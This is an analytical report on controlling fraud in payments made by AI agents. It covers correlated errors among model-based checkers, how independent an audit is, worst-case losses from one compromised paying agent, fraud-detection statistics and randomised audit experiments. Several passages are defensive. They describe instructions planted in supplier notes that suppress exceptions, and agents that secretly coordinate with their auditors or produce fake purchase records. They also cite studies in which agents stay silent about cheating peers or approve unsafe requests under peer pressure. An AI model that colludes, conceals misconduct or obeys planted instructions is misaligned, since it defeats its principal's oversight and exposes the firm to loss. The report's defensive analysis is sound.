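When p and q differ, the joint share can't exceed the smaller one. A checker that misses 10% and one that misses 30% together miss 3% if their misses are independent, and 10% at worst. The joint share can also fall below pq. Two checkers that each miss 10%, but never the same payments, together miss none. A firm should therefore look for a second checker that catches what the first tends to miss. If the first compares quantities, for example, the second could verify bank accounts.

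In this arrangement either checker can stop a payment, so adding the second checker raises both detection and false alarms. If the second is an exact copy of the first, it changes neither. Second-stage screening works the opposite way, reducing false alarms by sending a payment to a reviewer only if both tests flag it.

### How closely do models' errors agree?

The best available measurements come from tasks other than payments. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model had an average error correlation of about 0.68 on forecasting questions. A standard formula from survey sampling, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the effective number of independent opinions among n agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. At a correlation of 0.68, ten agents provide about 1.4 independent opinions. When ten of these agents traded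 in a simulated prediction market, the market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

Using models from different vendors doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the models' shared blind spots, because an event that nobody could have foreseen counts as an error for all three. Even two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The same-model figure has this weakness too.

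*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids much of the problem by using multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The overlap was greater between models that shared a provider or architecture, and between more accurate models even when they came from different providers. A firm that buys the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects. The study doesn't provide a joint miss rate, because it counts only the questions that both models got wrong.

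*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a test of AI judges that is a closer match to payment review. Nine judges from seven model families counted for about as much as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The table applies that figure and the same-model figure to two checkers that each miss 10% of improper payments.

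| Correlation between misses | Where the figure comes from | Both miss, out of 1,000 improper payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 10 |
| 0.44 | Judges from seven model families | 50 |
| 0.68 | Forecasting agents on one model | 71 |
| 1 | Full dependence | 100 |

Both middle rows assume that correlations from other tasks carry over to payments, which may not hold. Still, some dependence is likely even between checkers with nothing in common, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

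It's also uncertain how much a third or ninth reviewer would add, because two explanations fit the same results for pairs of reviewers at a correlation of 0.44. Every reviewer might miss the same improper payments, up to 4.6% of the total, in which case nine reviewers would do hardly better than three. Or payments might vary gradually in difficulty, in which case nine reviewers would miss only 0.9%. A firm could distinguish the two by planting fake payments and having at least three reviewers check each one. The predicted share that all three miss is 4.65% under the first explanation and 3.20% under the second.

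A program that compares an order with an invoice by fixed rules contains no language model, so it can't share a model's blind spots. But it can use the same data feed as the agent, and if that feed contains a corrupted delivery record, both will pass the payment. Their instructions can also contain the same mistake, for example if one employee set the wrong spending limit for both.

### Grading an audit's independence

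Professional codes usually treat an auditor as independent or not independent, and they look mainly at who pays and controls the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales:

- Control runs from an agent that reviews itself (0), through an in-house team (1) and an outside firm that the audited company pays (2), to an auditor that a third party such as a regulator appoints (3).
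- Shared technology runs from the same model, prompts and tools (0) to no shared learned component (3).
- Evidence runs from the agent's own account (0), through the provider's logs (1) and signed records that reveal later changes (2), to records from secure hardware that also proves which code produced them (3).

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, on the assumption that an attacker will target the weakest point. A regulator's auditor gets 0 if it runs on the same model as the agent it audits.

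The scheme is applied to an agent that performs three-way matching for a purchasing department. The table shows which faults each of three audits must catch, may catch or cannot catch. Its entries come from reasoning about the designs, and nobody ran the audits.

| Fault | The agent reports on itself | In-house team with a second agent on the same model and the provider's logs | Outside firm with a different model, fixed matching rules and tamper-evident logs |
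|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction in a supplier's note suppresses an exception | Cannot catch | May catch, but tends to miss what the agent missed | May catch, almost independently of the agent |
| A duplicate invoice has a changed payee | May catch | May catch, but tends to miss what the agent missed | Must catch |
| An operator rewrites the exception log afterwards | Cannot catch | Cannot catch | Must catch |
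| The agent and the auditing agent secretly coordinate | Does not arise | Cannot catch | Must catch |

The in-house audit gets a grade of 0, the same as the agent's report on itself, even though a real audit team carries it out. The team can't detect the rewritten log because the operator can alter the only record they have, and a better model wouldn't change that. By contrast, a fixed rule that adds up everything billed against one order will flag the duplicate invoice, because the total comes to 80 monitors when the firm ordered 40, whatever name is on the second invoice.

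Some entries under "must catch" are weaker than they look. The duplicate is certain to fail only if a rule covers it and both invoices refer to the order, and agent purchases often lack an order number. For secret coordination, the outside audit removes the shared vendor and tools through which the two agents could most easily communicate. Other channels may remain, and Ghanem and Al-Bander treat detection there as a matter of probability when they quantify the case.

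Those numbers come from assumed inputs. For the in-house audit, one assumption is that 90% of an auditing agent's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent, so the auditing agent catches about 10% of what the audited agent missed. Another is that the team reports 60% of what its agent finds, which lowers the figure to 5.9%. Other plausible inputs give results from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the calculation excludes anything the human auditors find on their own. The zero for the rewritten log doesn't depend on these inputs.

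The model's most useful comparison is between two ways to improve that audit. An outside firm that uses the audited agent's model surfaces 8.9% of the faults it is worst at. An in-house team with different technology and secure records surfaces 51.6%, or 30.6% on more cautious assumptions. The exact figures mean little, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a company with a limited budget should change the auditor's technology and evidence before it changes who employs the auditor. The comparison also shows a flaw in grading by the lowest score. In the main calculation, the in-house team gets grade 1 but surfaces more than an audit that scores 2 on every scale (51.6% versus 45.8%).

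A tamper-resistant record can also be incomplete. A company that applied the protocol to its own monitoring of web addresses had to exclude 82 addresses because its readings of them might have been partial. For 74 of these, the reading had stopped exactly at the software's size limit. The signature on such a record is still valid, and a payment log that ends before the bad payment will pass every tamper check. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to state what each record covers and whether the reading finished.

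### One compromised agent among honest parties

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much money the paying agent can still send to the wrong recipients if the duties stay divided and an attacker controls only that agent. A trusted issuer approves and signs a set of possible payments, the agent submits them, and a trusted executor checks each one and moves the money.

In the paper's example, the agent must make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Each payout has an original recipient and one alternative that the payer has also approved, but the agent may switch to the alternative for at most one payout. This leaves five permitted plans, since the agent can keep all four original recipients or switch any one of them. The payer then decides to correct the recipient of the 12-unit payout. The payments fall due before the executor can verify that decision, so all eight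 signed payments are still usable.

The executor could limit the total amount of corrected payments. That limit has to be at least 12, or the largest payout could never be corrected. But a limit of 12 also allows three corrected payments of 4 each. The compromised agent sends 12 units to the old recipient, who should no longer receive them, and 4 units to each of the three alternative recipients, who should receive nothing. All 24 units go to the wrong recipients, although every payment has a valid signature.

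If the executor instead limits the number of corrected payments to one, the agent can still pay the old recipient 12 units but can misdirect only one of the smaller payouts. The other two go to their proper recipients, and the agent misdirects 16 units in total.

| Limit on corrected payments | Wrong payments in the worst case | Units at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total amount of 12 units | Old recipient of the 12; alternative recipients of all three 4s | 24 |
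| One payment | Old recipient of the 12; alternative recipient of one 4 | 16 |

No policy with the same information can do better if it must also let every permitted plan go through on time. The 16-unit attack consists of the payments the agent would properly make if the payer had decided to correct one of the 4-unit payouts. The executor receives identical requests in both situations, so if it refuses them, it will also refuse an honest agent when the payer really has decided on that correction.

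When corrections change recipients but not amounts, the unavoidable risk is the sum of the largest 2q payouts, where q is the number of corrections the payer permits. With q = 0 nothing is at risk, and with q = 2 all 24 units are. When q = 2, the limit on number gives the same protection as the limit on amount, as it also does when all payouts are equal. In practice, the easiest way to reduce the risk is to permit fewer corrections.

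The result assumes that the issuer, the executor and its counters are honest and that the attacker can't forge signatures. Every route to the money must also use the same counter, because an agent that could obtain a fresh set of signed payments with a fresh allowance would escape the limit. The calculation counts the full amount of each wrong payment, before any refund, and doesn't estimate how often agents become compromised.

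The assumption about timing matters most. If the executor can verify the payer's decision before any payment is due, it can reject every wrong payment. If only the 12-unit payout can wait for verification, the risk still falls from 16 to 8 units with either type of limit.

Zheng and colleagues, three of whom work at the payments company FluxA, also compared the two limits on other sets of payments. In simulated batches of 16 to 64 payments, with corrections allowed for a quarter of them, the limit on number reduced the total worst-case loss by about 16 to 17%. On 760 existing test scenarios with one correction allowed, it reduced the loss by only 2.7%. The limit on number is easy to add, but it would rarely make a dramatic difference on its own. AP2 already supports limits on both amount and number and restricts overlapping mandates, so its users may not face this exact problem.

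### When every party is compromised

A rule that requires k parties to complete a payment gives no protection once k of them cooperate. A higher k helps if an attacker has to compromise each party separately. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of compromising three parties is one in a million. But if all three run on the same model and read the same supplier's note, one instruction planted in the note may work on all of them, and the chance may be close to 1%.

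Compromised parties can also produce all the paperwork of an honest purchase. One agent orders from a real-looking supplier, another confirms the delivery, and a third approves an invoice that matches the order and the delivery confirmation. The argument behind the 16-unit limit applies here too. If the records are identical to those of a proper purchase, any test that uses only those records, however sophisticated, must either pass the fake purchase or reject the real one.

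Detecting such a payment requires information that the compromised parties didn't supply, such as an outsider's count of the boxes or a complaint from a supplier who never received an order. Limiting the loss requires a cap that a separate institution enforces, such as a bank's limit on a card. Both remedies add an honest party to the division of duties. Without one, the agents can spend all the money they have access to, so the principal's remaining protection is to keep that amount small.

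## What investigated fraud cases show about detection

In past investigations, the information that exposed a fraud came most often from someone who noticed a problem and told somebody else.

### How 2,402 frauds came to light

The largest collection of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), examiners answered an online survey about the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, with the examiner reasonably sure who was responsible. Of the 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable, and these came from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, the median time to detection was 12 months, and 56% of the victims recovered nothing.

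| What first exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Examination of documents | 5% |
| Account reconciliation | 5% |
| Accident | 4% |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% |
| External audit | 2% |
| Other means, such as surveillance, the police or a confession | 10% |

Accidents exposed more frauds than automated monitoring did. Tips exposed 43% of cases in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) too, and they have been the most common means of detection in every edition since 1996. Their share varies by region, from 36% in the United States and Canada to 54% in Latin America and the Caribbean.

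These figures cover every kind of occupational fraud, including theft of stock. The kinds closest to an agent's work are billing schemes (21% of cases), such as invoices from invented suppliers, and tampering with cheques and other payments (10%). These lasted a median of 14 and 13 months respectively, slightly longer than the typical fraud.

### Why monitored firms lose less

Forty-nine percent of the victim firms had proactive data monitoring in place when the fraud occurred. Their median loss was $70,000, compared with $150,000 at the other firms, and their median fraud lasted 9 months, compared with 16. But automated monitoring exposed at most about 6% of the frauds at these firms, even assuming that every fraud it exposed was at one of them.

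Both findings can be true, because monitoring can reduce losses without exposing a fraud first. Employees who know that software checks every payment may steal less or stop sooner. An odd total in a monthly analysis may prompt a manager to investigate, and the examiner would then probably record management review as the detection method. The survey also covered only each examiner's largest case, so it would rarely include a small fraud that software stopped in its first week.

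The shorter duration could account for most of the lower loss. A loss of $150,000 over 16 months is about $9,400 a month, or about $84,000 over nine months. The calculation is rough because the median loss and the median duration may not come from the same case.

However, monitoring may not have caused any of the difference. The sample contains only detected frauds, and monitoring can change which frauds are detected. Suppose employees at five firms steal $20,000, $30,000, $100,000, $150,000 and $200,000. Without monitoring, the two smallest thefts go unnoticed, and the median known loss is $150,000. With monitoring, the firms detect all five thefts and the median falls to $100,000, even though the employees stole the same amounts.

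Firms with monitoring also differ from other firms in ways that affect fraud. For each of the 18 controls ACFE compared, the median loss was lower at firms that had the control. The median loss was 50% lower at firms with a code of conduct ($100,000 against $200,000), nearly as large a difference as the 53% for data monitoring, even though a code of conduct doesn't check any payments. The 12% of victims without a code probably lacked other safeguards too, and the same may be true of firms without monitoring.

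Company size explains little of the gap. Only 17% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees monitored their data, compared with 58% of larger ones, but median losses were between $100,000 and $126,000 at every size. To establish cause, researchers would have to assign monitoring at random, as they have done with audits.

### Override and collusion

The ACFE asked examiners for the main weakness behind each fraud. In 33% of cases the firm lacked the necessary controls, and in 19% it had controls but someone overrode them. Overrides were about equally common in frauds by ordinary employees, managers and executives.

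When an agent makes payments, the person to watch for overrides is whoever can change its permissions. Mercury lets only a person change a card's limit, which stops the agent from raising it but doesn't stop an employee who wants the agent to overspend. Monitoring therefore needs to cover both the payments and the record of who changed which limit and when.

Collusion was present in 49% of cases, and losses rose steeply with the number of people involved.

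| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Median loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

Groups stole faster than lone thieves but didn't go undetected for longer. For pairs, most of the increase may come from having a second thief, since $125,000 split between two is $62,500 each, not much more than one person took alone. In larger groups, seniority may also matter. Executives' frauds had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees, and an executive can more easily order or persuade others to help.

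Where segregation of duties works, a lone employee can't complete the theft, so there is no case to investigate. The frauds that remain are those where the thief found a partner or where nobody had divided the duties. Collusion will therefore be more common among them than among all attempts, so its frequency in investigated cases is not evidence that segregation of duties fails half the time.

### The frauds nobody finds

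ACFE's survey can't show what share of fraud stays hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that share using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large US listed companies were Andersen clients. After Enron's accounts came under suspicion in late 2001, these companies had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors also examined them more closely. Any fraud already under way had begun before anyone could foresee this scrutiny.

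The study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counts misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, and it makes two assumptions:

1. Before the collapse, fraud was equally common in both groups.
2. The extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at former Andersen clients.

The share of former Andersen clients caught is then the true rate of fraud, and the detection rate in normal times is

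detection rate = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

One measure counts restatements (corrections to published accounts), excluding those for clerical errors. The paper's totals imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%) had to restate. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection rate of 0.34. The rate for securities fraud exposed by auditors is 0.29, but it is based on only 21 cases.

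Combining these two measures, Dyck and colleagues give a best estimate of 0.33 for the detection rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, so about two thirds of corporate fraud goes undetected. Two other measures gave higher detection rates, 0.47 for shareholder lawsuits and 0.52 for enforcement actions by the SEC, the US securities regulator. The second assumption is less plausible for those measures, because a new auditor is unlikely to uncover something like price-fixing.

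If the scrutiny missed some fraud, the hidden share is larger than two thirds. But if Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies, the method overstates the hidden share. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant evidence of this. Andersen's clients did restate their accounts slightly more often in those years (16.4% against 13.7% for other companies). If that difference was real, the detection rate for restatements would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40. In 2004 to 2006, after the scrutiny had faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

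A harder problem is that a restatement needn't involve fraud. A nervous new auditor may reverse the old auditor's honest judgements, which would add restatements at former Andersen clients without revealing any fraud.

Other methods give quite different estimates. In *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2020) trained a prediction model on past enforcement actions, which implies that 22.3% of listed US firms misreport their finances. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They also cite a model by Zakolyukina that puts the detection rate for accounting manipulation at only 6%.

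These figures mostly concern companies that mislead their shareholders, and none of them is about payments. Only 6% of ACFE's cases involved fraud in financial statements. Payment fraud may be easier to detect because it leaves a bank record, or harder because many of the sums are too small for anyone to examine. If a detection rate of one third applied to the kinds of fraud ACFE studied, tips would expose about 14% of all such frauds, automated monitoring would expose about 1%, and 67% would never be detected.

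### Why people report fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) used news reports to trace how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies became public. Of these, 64 emerged through the company's own management or board. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group, which helps explain why tips matter so much. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%. The employees' share may be too low, because an employee could have secretly tipped off a journalist or investor who then got the credit.

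According to Dyck and colleagues, this is partly because employees may come across signs of fraud during ordinary work, while outside investors have to search for them. What employees learn at work probably also makes their tips more accurate than automated alerts, which fits the estimates that Redhead collected from people in banking.

Money also affects whether people report fraud. Under US law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Reporting is also risky. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

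It's less clear that training produces many more tips. ACFE reports that 71% of employee whistleblowers had received fraud training and 29% had not, and concludes that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip. But 67% of all the victim organisations trained their employees, so trained whistleblowers would outnumber untrained ones even if training had no effect. Allowing for this, employees at organisations that trained them were only about 1.2 times as likely to submit a tip as employees at organisations that didn't.

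### Tips when agents do the work

Employees supplied 55% of the tips in ACFE's study, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous. Employee tips therefore first exposed about 24% of all the frauds, and tips from customers and vendors about 14%. A firm that replaces its purchasing staff with agents could lose many employee tips, although other methods would presumably uncover some of the frauds later.

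When an employee buys 40 monitors, the warehouse clerk and the accounts clerk each learn something about the buyer's honesty while doing their own jobs. If an AI agent orders the monitors with a card, perhaps only the person who opens the boxes could notice a problem. If the agent buys data for another agent to use, there may be no person who could notice one.

Colleagues also notice how a person behaves. Examiners reported at least one behavioral warning sign in 84% of perpetrators, most often living beyond their means (39%). An agent gives no such signs, but they may be less useful for detection than these figures suggest. The survey covered only perpetrators, so it didn't measure how many honest employees also live beyond their means.

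Customers and vendors can still report an agent, but they won't notice or report every kind of fraud. A supplier will complain about an unpaid invoice, and perhaps about a demand for a kickback, but a supplier who overcharges has a reason to keep quiet. When ACFE asked who else had taken part in a fraud, vendors made up 29% of the answers. An honest supplier also needs a way to reach a person at the firm, because a purchasing agent that handles suppliers' email would receive the complaints about itself.

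Other agents could supply some of the missing tips. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested whether five leading models would report that someone had deleted entries from a log. When the agent had one teammate, every model reported the deletion in all 180 runs.

Agents were much less consistent in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), which placed them in teams with a peer that cheated. Anthropic's Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87 to 97% of their final reports, and the other models in 0 to 20%. Telling agents to expect an auditor made no significant difference (31% of those told mentioned the cheating, against 29% of those not told). A firm that wants its agents to report one another should therefore focus more on which model it uses than on warnings about audits.

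A model that reports misconduct may still approve an unsafe request when most of its teammates support it. In a software task in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Claude Opus 5.5 approved an unsafe request in 18 of 81 runs when one teammate supported it and in 39 of 81 when eight did. Two OpenAI models and one from Google never approved it.

Refusing to take part in misconduct is also different from reporting it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) follows agents through training in which they share rewards. At every stage of one scenario, at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, then recovered to 68%. In another scenario, reporting fell and did not recover. A firm that updates its agents' model would therefore need to test reporting separately from refusal.

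*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) offers a theory of why silence can persist when agents train on a shared reward. In a simplified version, k agents witness an unsafe task, and any one of them can stop it by reporting. The team earns R if the task goes ahead. Audits penalize silence, and D is the total penalty the witnesses can expect if none of them reports.

If everyone reports, the team gives up R and avoids D, so reporting is better than silence when D > R. But training usually changes behaviour gradually. If all the agents run on one model, each starts by reporting with some small probability p. The team then avoids penalties of only pD, while the chance that somebody stops the task is about kp, which costs it kpR on average. The first small step away from silence therefore pays only when

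D > kR

With three witnesses, penalties have to be three times as high to get a silent group to start reporting as to make universal reporting worthwhile. Extra witnesses help once agents are willing to report, but they make it harder to train silent agents to do so.

A firm could reward agents directly for reporting collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes two kinds of whistleblower agent. Peer agents would do ordinary work and earn a bounty for each report that an overseer verifies. Shadow agents would only watch messages, prices and shared memory for signs of collusion. Verification discourages false reports, but the firm has to pay for each check even when the report is wrong.

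A peer agent is more like a human colleague than a shadow agent is, because it can learn about other agents while doing its own task. A shadow agent is another monitor, and if it watches only what the colluding agents write, they can mislead it as they could any other monitor.

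## Field experiments on audits and auditors

Firms that monitor their payments lose less to fraud, but ACFE's survey can't show that monitoring is the reason. Economists have tested audits more directly, because several governments chose at random whom to audit. These experiments involved village officials, mayors and factories rather than software, but they are the best evidence on whether checking how people spend money changes how they spend it.

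### The deterrence condition

Economists usually start from a rule that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime. The threat of an audit deters a fraud if the chance of being caught, times the penalty, is greater than the gain:

a × v × F > G

Here a is the chance of an audit, v is the chance that an audit leads to a penalty, F is the penalty and G is the gain. Suppose a buyer can make $3,000 by colluding with a supplier, auditors examine 4% of purchases, and one in ten audits of crooked purchases leads to a penalty. To deter the buyer, the penalty would have to exceed $750,000, and few employers could impose that much. If an audit is certain, a penalty above $30,000 is enough. But if v or F is zero, more audits don't deter anyone.

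### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road, typically with a grant of around $8,800. He raised the chance of an audit from about 4% to 100% in 283 of the villages, selected at random by subdistrict. Before construction began, these villages learned that the government's audit agency would definitely audit the project and read its findings to an open village meeting.

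Once the roads were complete, engineers dug holes in each one to measure the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what each village had reported spending. The team also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost when none is stolen.

In villages without the audit threat, 27.7% of reported spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with it. The difference of 8.5 percentage points just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.058), and in one version of the analysis it shrinks to 4.8 points. On a broader measure that includes culverts and retaining walls, the difference is about 9 points in every version and is significant. The effect is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. An audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about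 $468.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made. Villages that the auditors also visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards.

The reported prices were almost exactly right, but officials stole by recording more rock and sand than they had bought. Comparing invoices with market prices would not have revealed the theft, so somebody had to measure what had arrived, as with the 40 monitors.

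Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money disappeared, probably because v was low. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural faults, such as missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. The size of the penalty seems to have mattered too. Olken estimated that only about 6% went missing under the audit threat where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose.

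Olken also tried to encourage tips. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also received anonymous comment forms. Neither measure clearly reduced missing spending on average. The forms appear to have reduced it by 5 to 9 points where schools distributed them, but not where neighbourhood heads did, apparently because the heads gave them to people who favoured the project. This evidence is weaker than the audit result, but it supports keeping complaints about a purchasing agent out of that agent's inbox.

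### Brazil's audit lottery

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to examine how they spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities on a repeat audit with those on their first audit in the same round. A lottery had picked both groups, so they should otherwise have been alike.

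Auditors in Brazil found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those that had not. Typical corruption there includes fake receipts and payments to firms that exist only on paper. Both groups faced the same chance of a future audit, so the study measures only what mayors learned from an earlier one. This may make the effect look small beside Olken's.

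Mayors also learned from audits of neighbouring municipalities. Each additional neighbour that had been audited reduced corruption by 7.5% where there was a local AM radio station, but had no detectable effect where there was no local media. After an audit, a police crackdown or a conviction of the mayor became 20% more likely. In a model by Avis and colleagues, fear of these legal consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption, though that figure depends on the model's assumptions.

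Past audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as incomplete forms or badly stored food. If the threat of punishment does little to prevent careless work by people, it is unlikely to prevent an agent from ordering the wrong monitors by mistake.

*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2011) describes a second Brazilian experiment, which tested the deterrence condition more directly. In May 2009, the audit agency told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Their annual risk of an audit rose to 25%, compared with about 5% elsewhere. The share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points.

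Health services didn't improve, even though their audit risk rose by as much. Litschig and Zamboni attribute the difference to v and F. Purchasing officials have to document every step and can go to prison for fraud. Health workers who don't turn up can lose their jobs at most, and an auditor can hardly prove how often a clinic was closed. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the penalties, and purchasing differs from health care in other ways.

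### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All of this assumes that auditors report what they find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested that assumption in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of taking all the required measurements, so some probably made up their readings.

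The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. The table shows how many readings for particulates, an air pollutant, fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading attracts little attention.

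| | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Forensic accountants can look for the same pattern in payments, such as a cluster at $99 when a card has a $100 cap. The cluster isn't proof by itself, because an agent may have good reason to choose a $99 product. Plants might likewise have aimed to pollute just under the limit, and Duflo and colleagues could rule that out only because they had the re-checks.

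Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system, so better auditors can't explain the change. Those plants also reduced their pollution, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that pay had its own effect, but every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time. Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky argue in *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?* (2025) that choosing auditors by lottery can also reduce corruption in public purchasing, though they describe the evidence as still modest. It is easier to remeasure pollution than to recheck whether a payment was proper, so a similar reform of financial audits might achieve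 less.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated that changing an auditor's technology helped more than changing the auditor's employer. The Gujarat result differs because their calculation was about which faults an auditor can see, while the problem in Gujarat was which faults an auditor would report. Monitoring software can have both problems, since the company that sells it has a client to please and may tune it to raise few flags. The principal could copy Gujarat's re-checks by having an independent reviewer examine a random share of the payments the program passed, and renew the vendor's contract only if the results are good.

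### An agent that fears no penalty

An AI agent can't go to prison, lose an election or pay a fine with its own money. For an agent already deployed, the penalty F is therefore zero in any ordinary sense, so more frequent audits won't deter it the way they deterred Indonesian officials.

During training, however, a penalty can change a model's behaviour. Suppose a model earns one point for completing a task with an improper payment and nothing for refusing. If training audits catch 5% of these payments, the penalty must exceed 20 points for refusing to score better on average. The same condition applies to people, but in training the effect doesn't depend on fear, because training favours whatever scores better. After training, an audit changes the model's behaviour only if it leads to retraining or new instructions.

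A warning in the instructions might also have some effect, since language models learn from text by people who do fear auditors. The warning didn't make agents significantly more likely to report cheating peers. Other experiments address whether it changes how agents themselves behave with money.

Deterrence still works on the people around the agent. An employee who raises the agent's spending limit, or a supplier who bills it for goods that never arrive, has a job or a contract to lose. If these people know that the agent's payments are audited, the audits could reduce fraud even if they have no effect on the agent's behavior.

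### What surprise audits can still do

Audits deter people who know about them in advance, while surprise audits show what happens when nobody has had time to prepare. Olken's audits were closer to announced audits than to surprise ones. In Gujarat, everyone knew that engineers would repeat 20% of the readings, but nobody knew which ones. For an agent, deterrence is the weakest of four reasons to run surprise audits.

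Audits find faults that someone can correct. If an auditor discovers that an agent pays for incomplete deliveries, the firm can require a delivery count before the next payment. Every agent with the same model and instructions probably has the same fault, so one finding may help the firm fix hundreds of agents. An audit of one dishonest clerk reveals much less about other clerks.

Surprise audits also let a firm estimate how often payments go wrong, including payments that no monitor flagged. If auditors check n randomly chosen payments and find nothing improper, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 payments. Reviewing 300 payments would cost about $4,900 at FinCEN's $16.33 per review. Showing that fewer than one payment in 10,000 is improper would take about 30,000 reviews and $490,000, so surprise audits can rule out common faults much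 more cheaply than rare ones. The estimate assumes that reviewers recognise every improper payment in the sample.

Finally, an audit can give the principal grounds to withdraw an agent's payment authority. Suppose an agent makes improper payments of $100 each, and auditors check a random 5% of all its payments. If they recognise every improper payment they check, the agent will have made 20 on average, worth $2,000, by the time they catch one. If they miss 30% of those they check, the average rises to about 29, worth $2,900. Auditing twice as many payments would halve these losses, whether or not the agent knows about the audits. This calculation applies only if the agent repeats the misconduct and the auditors check payments promptly. Withdrawing authority after an audit can't prevent a single large theft, which needs a spending limit instead.

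### When losses move elsewhere

Olken's auditors examined receipts and inspected roads, but they didn't check who had worked on the roads. In villages with the audit threat, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since on average 30% of the households surveyed had such work.

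The officials may have replaced theft with jobs for their families, or they may have wanted workers they could trust. Olken leans towards the first explanation, because villagers with many other social ties saw no similar increase. The relatives' wages for real work didn't count as missing money, so the fall in missing spending may overstate how much the audits reduced corruption. Litschig and Zamboni also can't rule out that corruption in Brazil moved to funds the auditors didn't examine or to a later year.

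Audits can also push honest people towards a worse procedure. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) studied public purchasing in Chile, where the audit agency used secret scores to help decide which public bodies to audit. Bodies just above a cutoff were more likely to be audited than otherwise similar bodies just below it. The comparison isn't randomised, but it comes close to being so near the cutoff.

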